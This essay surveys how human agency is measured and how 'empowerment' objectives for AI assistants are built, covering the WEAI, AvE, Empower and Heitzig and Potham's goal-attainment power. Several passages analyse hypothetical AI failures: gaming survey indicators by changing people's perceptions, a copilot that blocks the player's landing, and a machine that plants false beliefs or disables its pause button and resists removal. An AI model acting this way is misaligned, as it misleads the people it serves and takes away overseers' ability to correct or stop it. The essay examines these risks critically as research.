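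OCAP's length makes it somewhat harder to exploit, because an AI would have to influence many answers at once. But it could start with the questions that depend most on impressions. One is about how safe people feel walking near home, and persuading Ana that her street is safe is easier than putting up street lights. If the street is dangerous, persuading her would make her worse off while raising her score.

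### Measuring agency

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI) applies the Alkire-Foster method to agency. The International Food Policy Research Institute, Alkire's centre and the US government's aid agency launched it in 2012, after pilot surveys in Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda. Interviewers separately question a woman and, usually, a man in the same household about five areas: farming decisions, property and credit, income, community leadership, and time.

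When a woman takes little part in a decision, the survey asks to what extent she could make her own decision if she wanted to. This question is meant to capture the difference between fasting and starving. A woman who leaves decisions about the goats to her husband because they don't interest her can count as having enough say, while a woman who isn't allowed a say does not.

The original index has ten indicators, and a woman counts as empowered if she has enough in indicators that make up at least 80% of the total weight. If 60 of 100 women are empowered and the other 40 fall short, on average, in indicators that make up half the weight, the score for the five areas is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This score makes up nine-tenths of the index, and a measure of parity between women and men in the same household makes up the rest. To test the survey, the pilot teams compared its results with longer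 interviews about women's lives and examined how empowerment varied with age, education and wealth.

An AI could exploit the parity component by taking power away from men, since a woman reaches parity if she scores at least as well as the man in her house. If the AI made every decision on the farm, the couple would be equal. The AI would lose points on decision-making but gain some on workload, because the survey treats more than ten and a half hours' work in a day as too much. Parity carries only one-tenth of the weight, so this probably wouldn't raise the AI's overall score, but it might if a designer gave parity much more weight.

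Adapted expectations matter most in questions about what a woman could do if she wanted. Someone who has never disagreed with her husband about money doesn't know what would happen if she did. She may assume that he would listen, and Ana may assume the same of her assistant. An assistant that never refused a trivial request would strengthen Ana's belief without giving her any more control over important matters.

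The first version of the WEAI also included the Relative Autonomy Index, which psychologists developed to measure why people act as they do. It separates acting under outside pressure, acting to win approval or avoid blame, and acting on one's own values. In the version used in the WEAI, respondents rate how true each kind of reason is from 1 to 4, and the score is

3 × own values − 2 × outside pressure − 1 × approval or blame

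The index ranges from −9 to 9. Ana Vaz, Pierre Pratley and Alkire tested it using a national survey in Chad. Among other things, they checked whether the kinds of motive were related as the theory predicts, with outside pressure closer to seeking approval than to acting on one's own values. They judged the index broadly valid. But many respondents find the questions abstract. A shorter version of the WEAI left them out, and in a later version respondents are instead given descriptions of imaginary people with different motives and say whom they resemble.

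The index can distinguish a woman who grows maize because she believes in it from one who grows it to avoid her husband's anger. But it can't show whether a woman's situation produced her values. If she has come to believe that a good wife obeys, she may truthfully say that she obeys because she values obedience, and score 9. The contented Ana could also score 9 under full care, since nobody forces her to accept it and she thinks it is a sensible way to live. An AI told to maximise this index would try to make people value whatever they were already doing.

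Researchers can detect adapted standards by having people rate someone else's situation on the same scale as their own. Gary King and colleagues did this in a 2004 study of how much say people felt they had in government. Respondents in China reported having more say than respondents in Mexico, which had just voted out a party that had governed for seventy years. The researchers then asked respondents to rate several imaginary people, including one who suffered from political oppression. Over 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government below that person's. Using the ratings to correct for different standards reversed the ranking of the two countries.

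An evaluator could tell Ana about a woman who can't make a meal or pay a bill without a machine, then ask how independent that woman is. If Ana said the woman was independent "in a few things" but called herself completely independent, the evaluator would know to look further. The method works only if the assistant hasn't also changed Ana's general idea of independence.

### The missing measure of agency in the age of AI

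UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, subtitled *A Matter of Choice*, argues that coverage of AI's achievements distracts from what matters, the choices people have and can realise. One chapter examines how AI can enhance or subvert human agency, and UNDP warns that people who believe the hype about AI may lose agency as a result.

The statistics in the same report can't show whether this is happening. UNDP calculates six indices: the HDI, its inequality-adjusted version, two on gender, the MPI, and an HDI adjusted for pressure on the planet. The indicator closest to agency in any of them is women's share of seats in parliament. If assistants like Ana's spread to every household and raised incomes, most of these indices would improve even if people could no longer run their own lives.

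The latest edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, doesn't fill the gap because it is about nature. It introduces an index of people's relationship with nature and a pilot index of environmental hazards. It also finds that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. A government that wanted faster progress could reasonably turn to AI for help with health and income, but it would be relying on measures that don't record what people might lose.

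### What carries over to an AI's specification

Ana's supplier, or preferably an outside evaluator, could collect three kinds of evidence. The assistant's logs show what happens in the house. A questionnaire shows what she thinks she can do. A practical test, such as cooking one dinner or checking one bank statement without help, shows what she can actually do. The test is the hardest of the three to distort by changing her expectations, but it doesn't show whether she wants to cook. It makes sense to report the results separately, because an average would hide any disagreement between them.

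Using several indicators offers little protection if the assistant can influence all of them. Someone other than the assistant should ask the questions and run the tests, and the developer should keep some of the results out of the assistant's training. Those results are then less exposed to Goodhart's law, although a developer who repeatedly changes the assistant until they look good is still optimising the measure by hand. Engineers have also tried replacing questionnaires with estimates of people's options computed from a model of their surroundings, but such a measure can become a target too.

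If a developer does combine the indicators, the weights should be explicit. Ravallion could calculate the monetary value UNDP's index placed on a year of life because UNDP publishes its formula. A reward model trained on people's ratings also makes trade-offs, but they aren't written down. A developer could still estimate them by testing how much added contentment the system accepts in exchange for the loss of one of Ana's skills, and then ask her whether she agrees. She might well object if the system treated half a point of contentment as enough to make up for a lost skill.

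Thresholds prevent an AI from making some of these trades. The village example suggests applying them to each capability separately, with no second cutoff below which deprivations stop counting. The AI should get credit for helping someone who remains far below a threshold, or it will concentrate on people just below it. For Ana, the three minimum abilities suggested for full care would each need a separate check, since high scores on two would be little use to her if she didn't know how to cancel.

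The people being measured can also improve the list. When El Salvador designed its national poverty index, officials consulted people in poor communities. The index, adopted in 2015, includes restrictions caused by crime and access to public spaces for recreation, neither of which is in the global MPI. Users of household assistants would probably suggest things that engineers had missed. People who had given up an assistant might be especially helpful, because they would have found out which skills they had lost.

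However, a woman who has disliked cooking for fifty years could fairly refuse to participate in a cooking test, and an evaluator who insisted would be making the same mistake as the assistant that made lessons compulsory. If she refused, her supplier would have no warning when she lost the skill.

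## Empowerment as a training objective

Questionnaires and cooking tests need Ana's cooperation, and somebody has to decide what they should cover. Some machine-learning researchers try to avoid both problems by having a machine estimate how much a person's actions affect what happens next, and training it to increase that effect.

A machine trained to empower a person doesn't need to infer the person's goals or have a theory of the good life. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), measures of this kind depend mostly on which actions lead to which results, and with what probability. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes such a measure as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. Asimov's First Law forbids robots to harm people, which is little help to a robot that doesn't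 know what counts as harm. The empowerment measure doesn't require the robot to understand human language or conventions.

### Influence measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, named the quantity empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) links it to a maxim of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Formally, empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions *A* and the later state of the world *S*:

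*E* = max [ *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*) ]

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once we know what the person did. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the actions. Engineers use the same formula to work out how much information a telephone line can carry, with the signal sent in place of Ana's action and the signal received in place of the outcome.

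If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes. Suppose Ana is in a room and must leave it on her next move.

| Room | Actions | Places she can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four exits to different places | 4 | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| One exit | 1 | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
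| Four buttons that open the same door | 4 | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

She can choose among the four buttons, but her choice changes nothing. If she could also stay where she is, each room would have one more outcome, and the figures would be 2.32, 1 and 1.

Empowerment also depends on how reliably each exit leads to the same place. If each exit took her to the wrong place one time in ten, with the other three places equally likely, her empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 1.37. If every exit took her to one of the four places at random, it would be 0, even though she could still end up in any of them.

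The formula takes a maximum, so a person's habits don't affect the score. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, not what it actually does. Sen wanted the same feature in a measure of capability. A person who is fasting can choose whether to eat, which is worth 1 bit, while a person who is starving has no such choice and scores 0 bits. The pampered pet also scores low, even if it is happy. If dinner arrives at seven whatever Ana does, she has no empowerment over dinner, and persuading her not to mind wouldn't raise her score.

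### Helpers that don't know the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", applied the measure to helping people. They describe a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry a person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let the person walk. Their method favours clearing the path, which doesn't require the robot to know where the person is going. It trains the helper to maximise

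*R* = *R*(general) + *c* · *E*(person)

The general reward covers requirements such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

The first test used a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares, where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. A rival helper guessed the person's goal from their moves and shifted blocks accordingly. With four blocks around the person, this goal-guessing helper succeeded in every trial when it chose between two goals and one of them was right. It succeeded in 55% of trials when the right goal wasn't among the candidates, and in 50% when it considered every square. Sometimes it put a block on the goal itself, and the person then stood waiting beside the block, which gave the helper no further clues. The empowerment helper succeeded in every trial, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the goal-guessing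 helper had two candidates that included the right goal.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see where the flags were. One version was rewarded for successful landings, and the other also got a small empowerment bonus. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each moment and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot that got the bonus and 17% with the other.

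The copilot with the bonus mostly steadied the craft, and players' comments suggested that this took away some of their sideways control. They rated their control higher with the bonus, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When the researchers set *c* too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A craft on the ground can't go anywhere else, so a copilot rewarded mostly for keeping options open has an incentive to prevent the landing that the player wants.

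*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) removed the need for a simulator. Its helper learns by watching another agent, the leader, and tries to increase the leader's choice. The paper uses three measures of choice: the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps, the entropy of those states, and the entropy of the leader's next move. The last is by far the easiest to compute, but it would also rise if a helper made the leader less sure what to do.

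In Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, all the leaders were computer programs. In one gridworld, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so that the leader could reach an apple. In a foraging game where two agents had to cooperate to collect apples, the choice-maximising helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward, and far better than one acting at random. In a game of tag, three choice-maximising helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers suggest that the leader's choice gave the helpers constant feedback, whereas the leader's reward gave them little until it was caught.

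When the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, the helper sometimes blocked the entrance, because a corridor offers the leader few places to go. This happened when the helper looked only a few steps ahead but still gave weight to the leader's later choices. Looking further ahead fixed the problem. Ana's wish to sit up with her sick friend raises the same problem. A sickroom at night offers few options, so an assistant that looked only a few steps ahead would have a reason to keep her out of it.

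### Influence over the future as people actually behave

The early methods struggled in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the maximum with effective empowerment, the information that a person's current action carries about later states, given how the person and the helper actually behave, summed over time with less weight on the distant future. Their system, Empowerment via Successor Representations, learns to predict the future with and without knowing the person's latest action. The helper's reward increases with how much knowing the action improves the prediction.

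In a gridworld with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than AvE but ended up about as good. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the human cook. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

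| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The improvement over AvE in the Cramped Room is very large, but the random helper is a more informative comparison because it did about as well as the older methods or better. In one kitchen, the trained helper learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another. It ignored a second pot that was nearly full, because following the cook's lead gave the cook's action more effect.

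Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and success. If the helper looks far enough ahead, then

√*E* ≤ (β / *e*) · *J*

Here *J* is the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, β is the reliability of their choices, as in the Boltzmann model, and *e* is about 2.72. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on *J*. But the proof assumes that every state is equally likely to be what the person wants. People want a cooked dinner more often than a burnt one, and some of the things they want most are in states that leave them few options, such as the end of a corridor.

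The change also removes the main thing empowerment had in common with capability, which is that both count options a person doesn't use. Someone who is certain to keep fasting always takes the same action, so that action carries no information, and their effective empowerment over eating is 0, the same as a starving person's. If Ana never cooks, the measure is the same whether or not she still could.

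Myers and colleagues also warn that maximizing empowerment can conflict with what people want. Having a child, for example, limits where a couple can travel on holiday, but people don't want an assistant that tries to stop them from having children.

### Teaching a language model when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, moved from games to a coding assistant that suggests what a programmer might type next. Such assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long block of code and then spends time fixing a wrong assumption in it. Asking what the programmer wants would avoid this but interrupt the work.

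Their method, Empower, needs only text that people have written, with no ratings and no statement of anyone's goals. It takes a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has a language model calculate how probable the real continuation was, token by token. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) It keeps the longest stretch that satisfies

−log₂ P(stretch | text so far) < η

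The researchers then train the assistant to write exactly that stretch and stop. They assume the person would have accepted those words as a suggestion, since the person wrote them.

Suppose Ana is answering an invitation. The model gives the next three words of her polite opening probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, for a combined probability of 0.85. The fourth word begins her answer, and the model gives it only 0.5, which would lower the combined probability to 0.42. With η = 0.32, the combined probability has to stay above 2^−0.32, or 0.80, so the assistant learns to write the first three words and leave Ana to accept or decline.

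The rule that the assistant stops where its prediction is uncertain approximates effective empowerment. A word can't carry more information about the finished text than its own entropy, and the word's surprisal under the model gives a rough estimate of that entropy. Predictable words therefore give the writer little influence, and the writer loses little by leaving them to a machine. But entropy is only an upper limit on influence. A programmer's choice between naming a variable "count" and "total" may be hard to predict and make no difference. The assistant therefore doesn't always stop where the decision matters.

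In the experiments, another language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the "human" text by attempting 4,138 programming puzzles. Gemma also played the programmer in the first test, on 554 new puzzles. With a small Llama model as its assistant, Gemma solved 17.6% of them when the assistant was trained with Empower and 7.0% with the best alternative.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each spent 25 minutes alone on a Python problem, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the Empower assistant, with η raised to 4, and the other was the same Llama model without Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

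| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, although people rejected over 90% of suggestions from both assistants. These averages imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but people's ratings of the suggestions' relevance did not differ significantly.

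Participants clearly preferred the trained assistant, but that may have been because it was briefer rather than because it empowered them. It made fewer suggestions, which were about half as long, and the study had no equally brief untrained assistant for comparison. No one tested whether participants understood their programs better or could write the next one alone.

Ellis and colleagues expect the method to work beyond coding. An assistant could notice when a person's next action is predictable and take it for them. In Ana's house this comes close to full care. If she makes lentil soup every Tuesday, Tuesday's dinner is the kind of task the assistant should take over. She would still cook the unusual dinners, but routine ones are most of her practice. In Huang and Vishnoi's model her skill would fade without them, and she could lose the ability to cook even if the assistant left every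 interesting decision to her.

### Is empowerment almost all we need?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment, has made the boldest case for the idea. He starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things, such as knowledge, health, money and influence, because these help with nearly any long-term plan. AI safety researchers usually see this as a danger, because a machine with almost any goal may seek power. Cannell applies the thesis to people instead. He argues that if power helps people with nearly anything they might want, a machine that increases their power will serve them without having to learn what they want.

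He adds that a capable AI must in any case model the world and the people in it. An AI that seeks power for itself has to estimate its own future influence, and an altruistic one would make the same estimate for someone else. He also thinks that the values that conflict most with empowerment are the most likely to change over the centuries, so building them into a machine could be a disastrous mistake.

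One objection is that people make mistakes, and more power lets them make bigger ones. Cannell largely concedes this. An AI that perfectly empowered humanity could still leave people worse off than one that perfectly understood their values. A critic of paternalism may accept this drawback, but it weakens the claim that the AI needs no information about what is good for people.

Short-term pleasures cause more trouble. An expensive dinner eaten alone uses up money without increasing Ana's future options, so a pure empowerment maximiser would prefer that she save the money. Critics also mention a protester who chains herself to a tree and a person who wants to die. Cannell replies that many apparent sacrifices are really exchanges, as when someone spends money on an evening that strengthens a friendship. He accepts that the solitary dinner is an exception, which is why he says "almost", and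 suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He thinks the machine should prevent suicide, and counts this in favour of his view. One critic answers that euthanasia is legal in several countries and sometimes the right choice. The machine would be overruling one of the most serious decisions a person can make, even though the empowerment measure was supposed to avoid judging people's goals.

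Critics cite the hovering copilot as evidence that the problem is real. Cannell answers that the game is too short to be a fair test, since a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would be more empowered by landing. This is plausible, and a longer horizon did unblock the corridor in Franzmeyer and colleagues' work. But a longer horizon also strengthens the case for never spending anything. Designers would have to find a horizon long enough to keep corridors open and short enough to let people buy dinner, and Ana, at 74, might reasonably want a different horizon than a 20-year-old woman would.

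The deepest disagreement is about changed values. Critics fear that an AI would persuade people to want power for its own sake, because people who want other things spend their power to get them. Cannell says the AI would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals, though it might make people more patient. He has a point about the original formula, which doesn't include a person's wants, so changing them can't raise the score. But he also says that a realistic version must consider what a person is able and likely to do, since everyone could in principle type a password that unlocks a fortune. If the measure depends on likely behaviour, the AI can change the score by changing the person. Neither version of the formula protects the values Ana has now.

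### How close this comes to capability

Empowerment measures what people could do, and it partly reflects conversion factors. In an example sketched by Du and colleagues, opening a door that is too narrow for a person does not increase that person's empowerment.

However, the measure doesn't account for how valuable the options are. Four exits to a garden, a library, a café and a railway station are worth 2 bits, and so are four exits to four different coal cellars. A choice of forty soups scores 5.3 bits, while the choice between cooking and being served scores 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the formula contains no variable for goals. The formula also leaves out whether people can foresee what their actions will do. A panel of a thousand unlabelled buttons, each of which changed Ana's life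 in a different and lasting way, would give her almost 10 bits and no useful control. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise objects that channel capacity omits people's limited rationality and whether they can attain their goals. An assistant that empowers one person may also take power from someone else, which is the subject of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025).

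People don't always want more influence. A woman who has disliked cooking for fifty years may want dinner to be served without being consulted about it. An AI trained to maximise empowerment would score higher if it asked her every evening which of forty soups she wanted. Capability theorists can at least say that choosing between soups isn't on their list of the capabilities that matter for welfare.

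Like London and Heidari's model, the measure allows a good deal of dependence. It gives a low score to a machine that decides everything for Ana, but a high score to one that carries out whatever she says, even if she can no longer do anything herself. To detect this dependence, a designer would again have to repeat the calculation without the machine.

Doing without a list is also difficult. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent need not care about the whole future state, and so includes a "sensor" that selects which parts count. Choosing the sensor in Ana's house therefore means deciding which differences between dinners count, just as sorting them into kinds did. Whoever sets the sensor, the horizon and the weight *c* makes many of the decisions that Nussbaum makes openly, but makes them in a configuration file that Ana is unlikely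 to read.

A designer could combine the two approaches by using a short public list, such as Begon's areas of control, to set the sensor. The list would name food, money, movement and company. The machine would estimate how much Ana's decisions affect each area, up to a cap, so extra soups would soon stop counting. It would still have to infer which differences within an area matter to her, but it wouldn't need a view about how she ought to eat or whom she ought to see.

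So far the evidence comes from short tasks with clear endings. Human participants played 50 rounds of a video game with each copilot or spent 15 minutes on a puzzle with each assistant. Other experiments replaced people with programs, whose skills could not fade from lack of practice.

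## Measuring power by attainable goals, for one person and for many

An empowerment score measures how much a person's actions change what happens next, but not whether the person can bring about anything they might want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independent researcher Ram Potham propose an objective for AI systems that takes goals into account. They say the capability approach inspired it. The objective is based on goal-attainment power, which measures in bits how many possible goals a person could reach, and how reliably.

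A machine with this objective needs a list of goals Ana might have, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of how she would behave if she had each goal. It doesn't try to work out what she wants. Heitzig and Potham chose this over London and Heidari's approach, which uses a list of basic capabilities, because such a list is hard to compile and the machine would have to understand what each item means.

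### From one goal to everyone's future

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Ana is at her sick friend's bedside. Her capability to attain a goal *g*, written *C*(*g*), is 1 once she has attained it and 0 if she can no longer do so. In between, it is

*C*(*g*) = γ · (average *C*(*g*) over the states that may come next)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so *C*(*g*) is the chance of attaining the goal, reduced slightly for each step it takes. If Ana has an 80% chance of reaching her friend in three steps and γ is 0.99, then *C*(*g*) = 0.8 · 0.99³ ≈ 0.78. The axioms at this level also allow more complicated formulas, but Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for practical reasons.

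Her individual power combines all her possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

Here the axioms do more of the work. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the ones above it.

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Every goal counts alike and independently of the others, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | A sum over goals of some function of *C* |
| Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | A function that curves upwards |
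| Marking down every goal by the same factor never changes which situation ranks higher | A power of *C*, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up | The logarithm |

The axioms don't fix ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can choose freely among *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power, and with ζ = 2, someone who gets one of the *k* at random, whatever they do, has −log₂ *k* bits.

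Suppose Ana's evening can go four ways: a good dinner at home, getting her accounts in order, a concert in town, or a night with her friend. The table gives her chance of getting each one if she tries for it, ignoring the discount.

| Ana's situation | Dinner | Accounts | Concert | Friend | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine does whatever she asks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
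| A machine serves dinner whatever she asks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| No machine, skills kept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.24 | 1.70 bits |
| No machine, cooking and accounts lost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.71 bits |

As with channel capacity, a machine that always decides on dinner leaves her with no power, and talking her out of wanting to see her friend wouldn't raise the score. The sum covers the goals she might have, whether or not she has them now.

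The requirement to favour attainable goals is harder to accept. If Ana has a 0.8 chance of dinner and a 0.2 chance of seeing her friend, the squares add up to 0.68. At 0.9 and 0.1, they add up to 0.82. An assistant therefore scores higher by making dinner more certain and letting the visits become rarer. Nussbaum's thresholds would have the opposite effect, because they direct help to whatever a person can barely do.

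The choice of goals can also give a high score to someone who is kept like a pampered pet. In the table, each evening fulfils exactly one goal. Suppose the list instead contained "dinner is served", "the house is warm" and "the bills are paid". A machine that provided all three whatever Ana did would give her log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, although she had decided nothing, and Wozniak's dog would also score well. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, their 2025 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham recommend goals that don't overlap in this way. The 2026 version requires only that every state of the world fulfil at least one goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the score by including many variants of some goals and few of others. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but then the score depends on how finely the machine's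 model divides the world into states.

To combine people, the objective uses

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The sum includes everyone the machine affects. Each person contributes a powerlessness of 2^(−ξ*I*), which halves with every extra bit of power if ξ is 1. This form follows mainly from two requirements: adding an all-powerful person must not change the total, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must increase it.

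The last layer covers the future:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−η*P*ₜ))^ρ]

The machine adds up powerlessness over all future moments *t*, weighting later ones less by its own discount factor γᵣ, and averages over possible outcomes. The axioms permit several forms for this step, including ones that reward uneven power. Heitzig and Potham chose the form that penalises both unevenness over time and uncertainty. If η is 1 and there is no discounting, having 2 bits this year and 2 next year is better than having 1 and then 3, because total powerlessness is ¼ + ¼ rather than ½ + ⅛.

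Looking ahead in this way fills a gap in London and Heidari's model, which compares a person's options only at the time of the interaction. A machine that maximised *L* would take into account the power Ana will have in two years, provided it predicted that her skills would fade.

The machine maximises *L* only softly, meaning that it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect their formulas to miss some important aspects of power, and they worry that a machine pushing *L* as high as possible would damage whatever the formulas leave out.

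### How such a machine would behave

The menu problem is a good test, because counting options and channel capacity both favour offering Ana forty soups. Goal-attainment power takes human error into account. If people choose according to the Boltzmann model, with β measuring how reliably they pick the option they are after, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

When β and ζ are both 2, this comes to 6.4, so the machine would offer about six. The table applies the underlying formula to Ana's dinners.

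| Menu | Power if β = 2 | Power if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cook or be served | 0.63 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Six soups | 1.09 bits | 2.33 bits |
| Forty soups | 0.02 bits | 3.77 bits |

At β = 2, a choice of forty soups is nearly worthless, because Ana would get the soup she wanted only 16% of the time. But a choice of six soups still scores higher than being able to cook, and if she chooses more reliably, forty soups score highest again. Accounting for her mistakes limits how many options the measure favors, but doesn't affect what those options are. The calculation also treats getting leek soup instead of potato as a complete failure.

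Human error also gives the machine a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose Ana wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she contradicts herself, the machine starts again. With γ at 0.99, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the machine obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks back once, and 0.958 if it asks back twice. One confirmation is best because the delay from further checking lowers her chance more than catching extra mistakes raises it. A machine that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask. The result assumes that her errors are independent slips, so it doesn't apply if a fraudster has persuaded her to transfer her savings, because she will then confirm the transfer every time the machine asks.

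The machine would also make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. Heitzig and Potham prove that if a person is perfectly rational and considers possible anything the machine hasn't ruled out, the machine does at least as well by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway. For example, it might label a button and always respond to it in the same way. If it had only a few buttons, it would choose the behaviours that together served the widest range of goals. For Ana, a commitment could ease Pettit's worry about depending on goodwill, as long as somebody other than the machine could enforce it.

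Some of the predicted behaviour is paternalist. The machine would give people the means to harm themselves only if it estimated that they were very unlikely to do so. If Ana asked for a ladder to clear her gutters, it would compare the power she would gain now with the power she would lose in a fall. London and Heidari would have it warn her and then let her decide, because she can understand a warning. In the machine's calculation, her considered decision matters only as evidence of how likely she is to fall. The same calculation gives it a reason to drive her to her sick friend at night, because being with her friend is one of her possible goals, but that reason would weaken if the lost sleep made her less able to do things later.

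Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that while increasing people's power, the machine might increase its own even more, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose a cookery class survives only as long as its members expect each other to keep coming, and several are quietly planning to leave. Everyone might keep more options if the machine led them to think that attendance was secure. A penalty on the gap between people's expectations and the machine's predictions would discourage this and encourage the machine to share its information.

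That penalty wouldn't stop the machine from changing what people want. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* raises this problem for all attempts to define helpfulness by people's goals. It argues that those goals are partly undetermined and easy to manipulate, and that nobody has found a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them. As long as every possible goal counts equally, the machine gains nothing directly by changing Ana's mind. But Heitzig and Potham also consider a compromise in which the machine learns which goals she is likely to have and gives them more weight. This would make it more useful to her, but it could then also raise its score by steering her towards goals that are easy to fulfil, which would bring back the problem of adaptive preferences.

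Switching the machine off is harder still. In the theory, the machine would usually let people pause it, since they lose its help only for a while. It would often prevent them from removing it permanently, because they would then lose its help for good. Its willingness to be paused also depends on how much they need it. When people have plenty of power either way, the pause button is worth keeping only if

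*p* · γᵣ · *d* < 1

where *p* is the chance at each step that someone will press it and *d* is the number of bits of power that people lose while the machine is off. If *d* doubles, the chance of a pause that the machine will accept is halved. A person who has come to rely on the machine for everything therefore gives it a stronger reason to disable the button, at a time when being able to stop it matters most.

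In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) instead propose a system whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. The power to correct the machine would then come before everything else and not compete with people's other powers. This would suit Ana if she were one of the designated people, but if only the supplier were designated, she would depend on the supplier's goodwill.

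Most of these predictions come from mathematical toy cases, and the ones about ladders and false beliefs come from informal reasoning. The 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also reports a small experiment in which a simulated person stood behind a locked door on a small grid, and a robot learned to increase the number of squares the person could reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person was heading for. A good assistant should give this kind of help, but the simulated person couldn't forget how to walk, so the experiment couldn't show whether the robot would let someone become dependent on it.

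### Counting the machine's help

Goal-attainment power includes the machine's help, as do London and Heidari's model and channel capacity. In the table of evenings, Ana has 2 bits of power with an obedient machine, whether she has kept her skills or lost them. Without the machine, she has 1.70 bits if she has kept them and 0.71 if she has lost them.

Heitzig and Potham recognise this and propose correcting it by making the machine assume, at every step, some chance that it will break down and do nothing, temporarily or for good. They suggest setting this chance above 1 − γᵣ, which is 1% if γᵣ is 0.99. The machine would then have a reason to prepare people for its absence.

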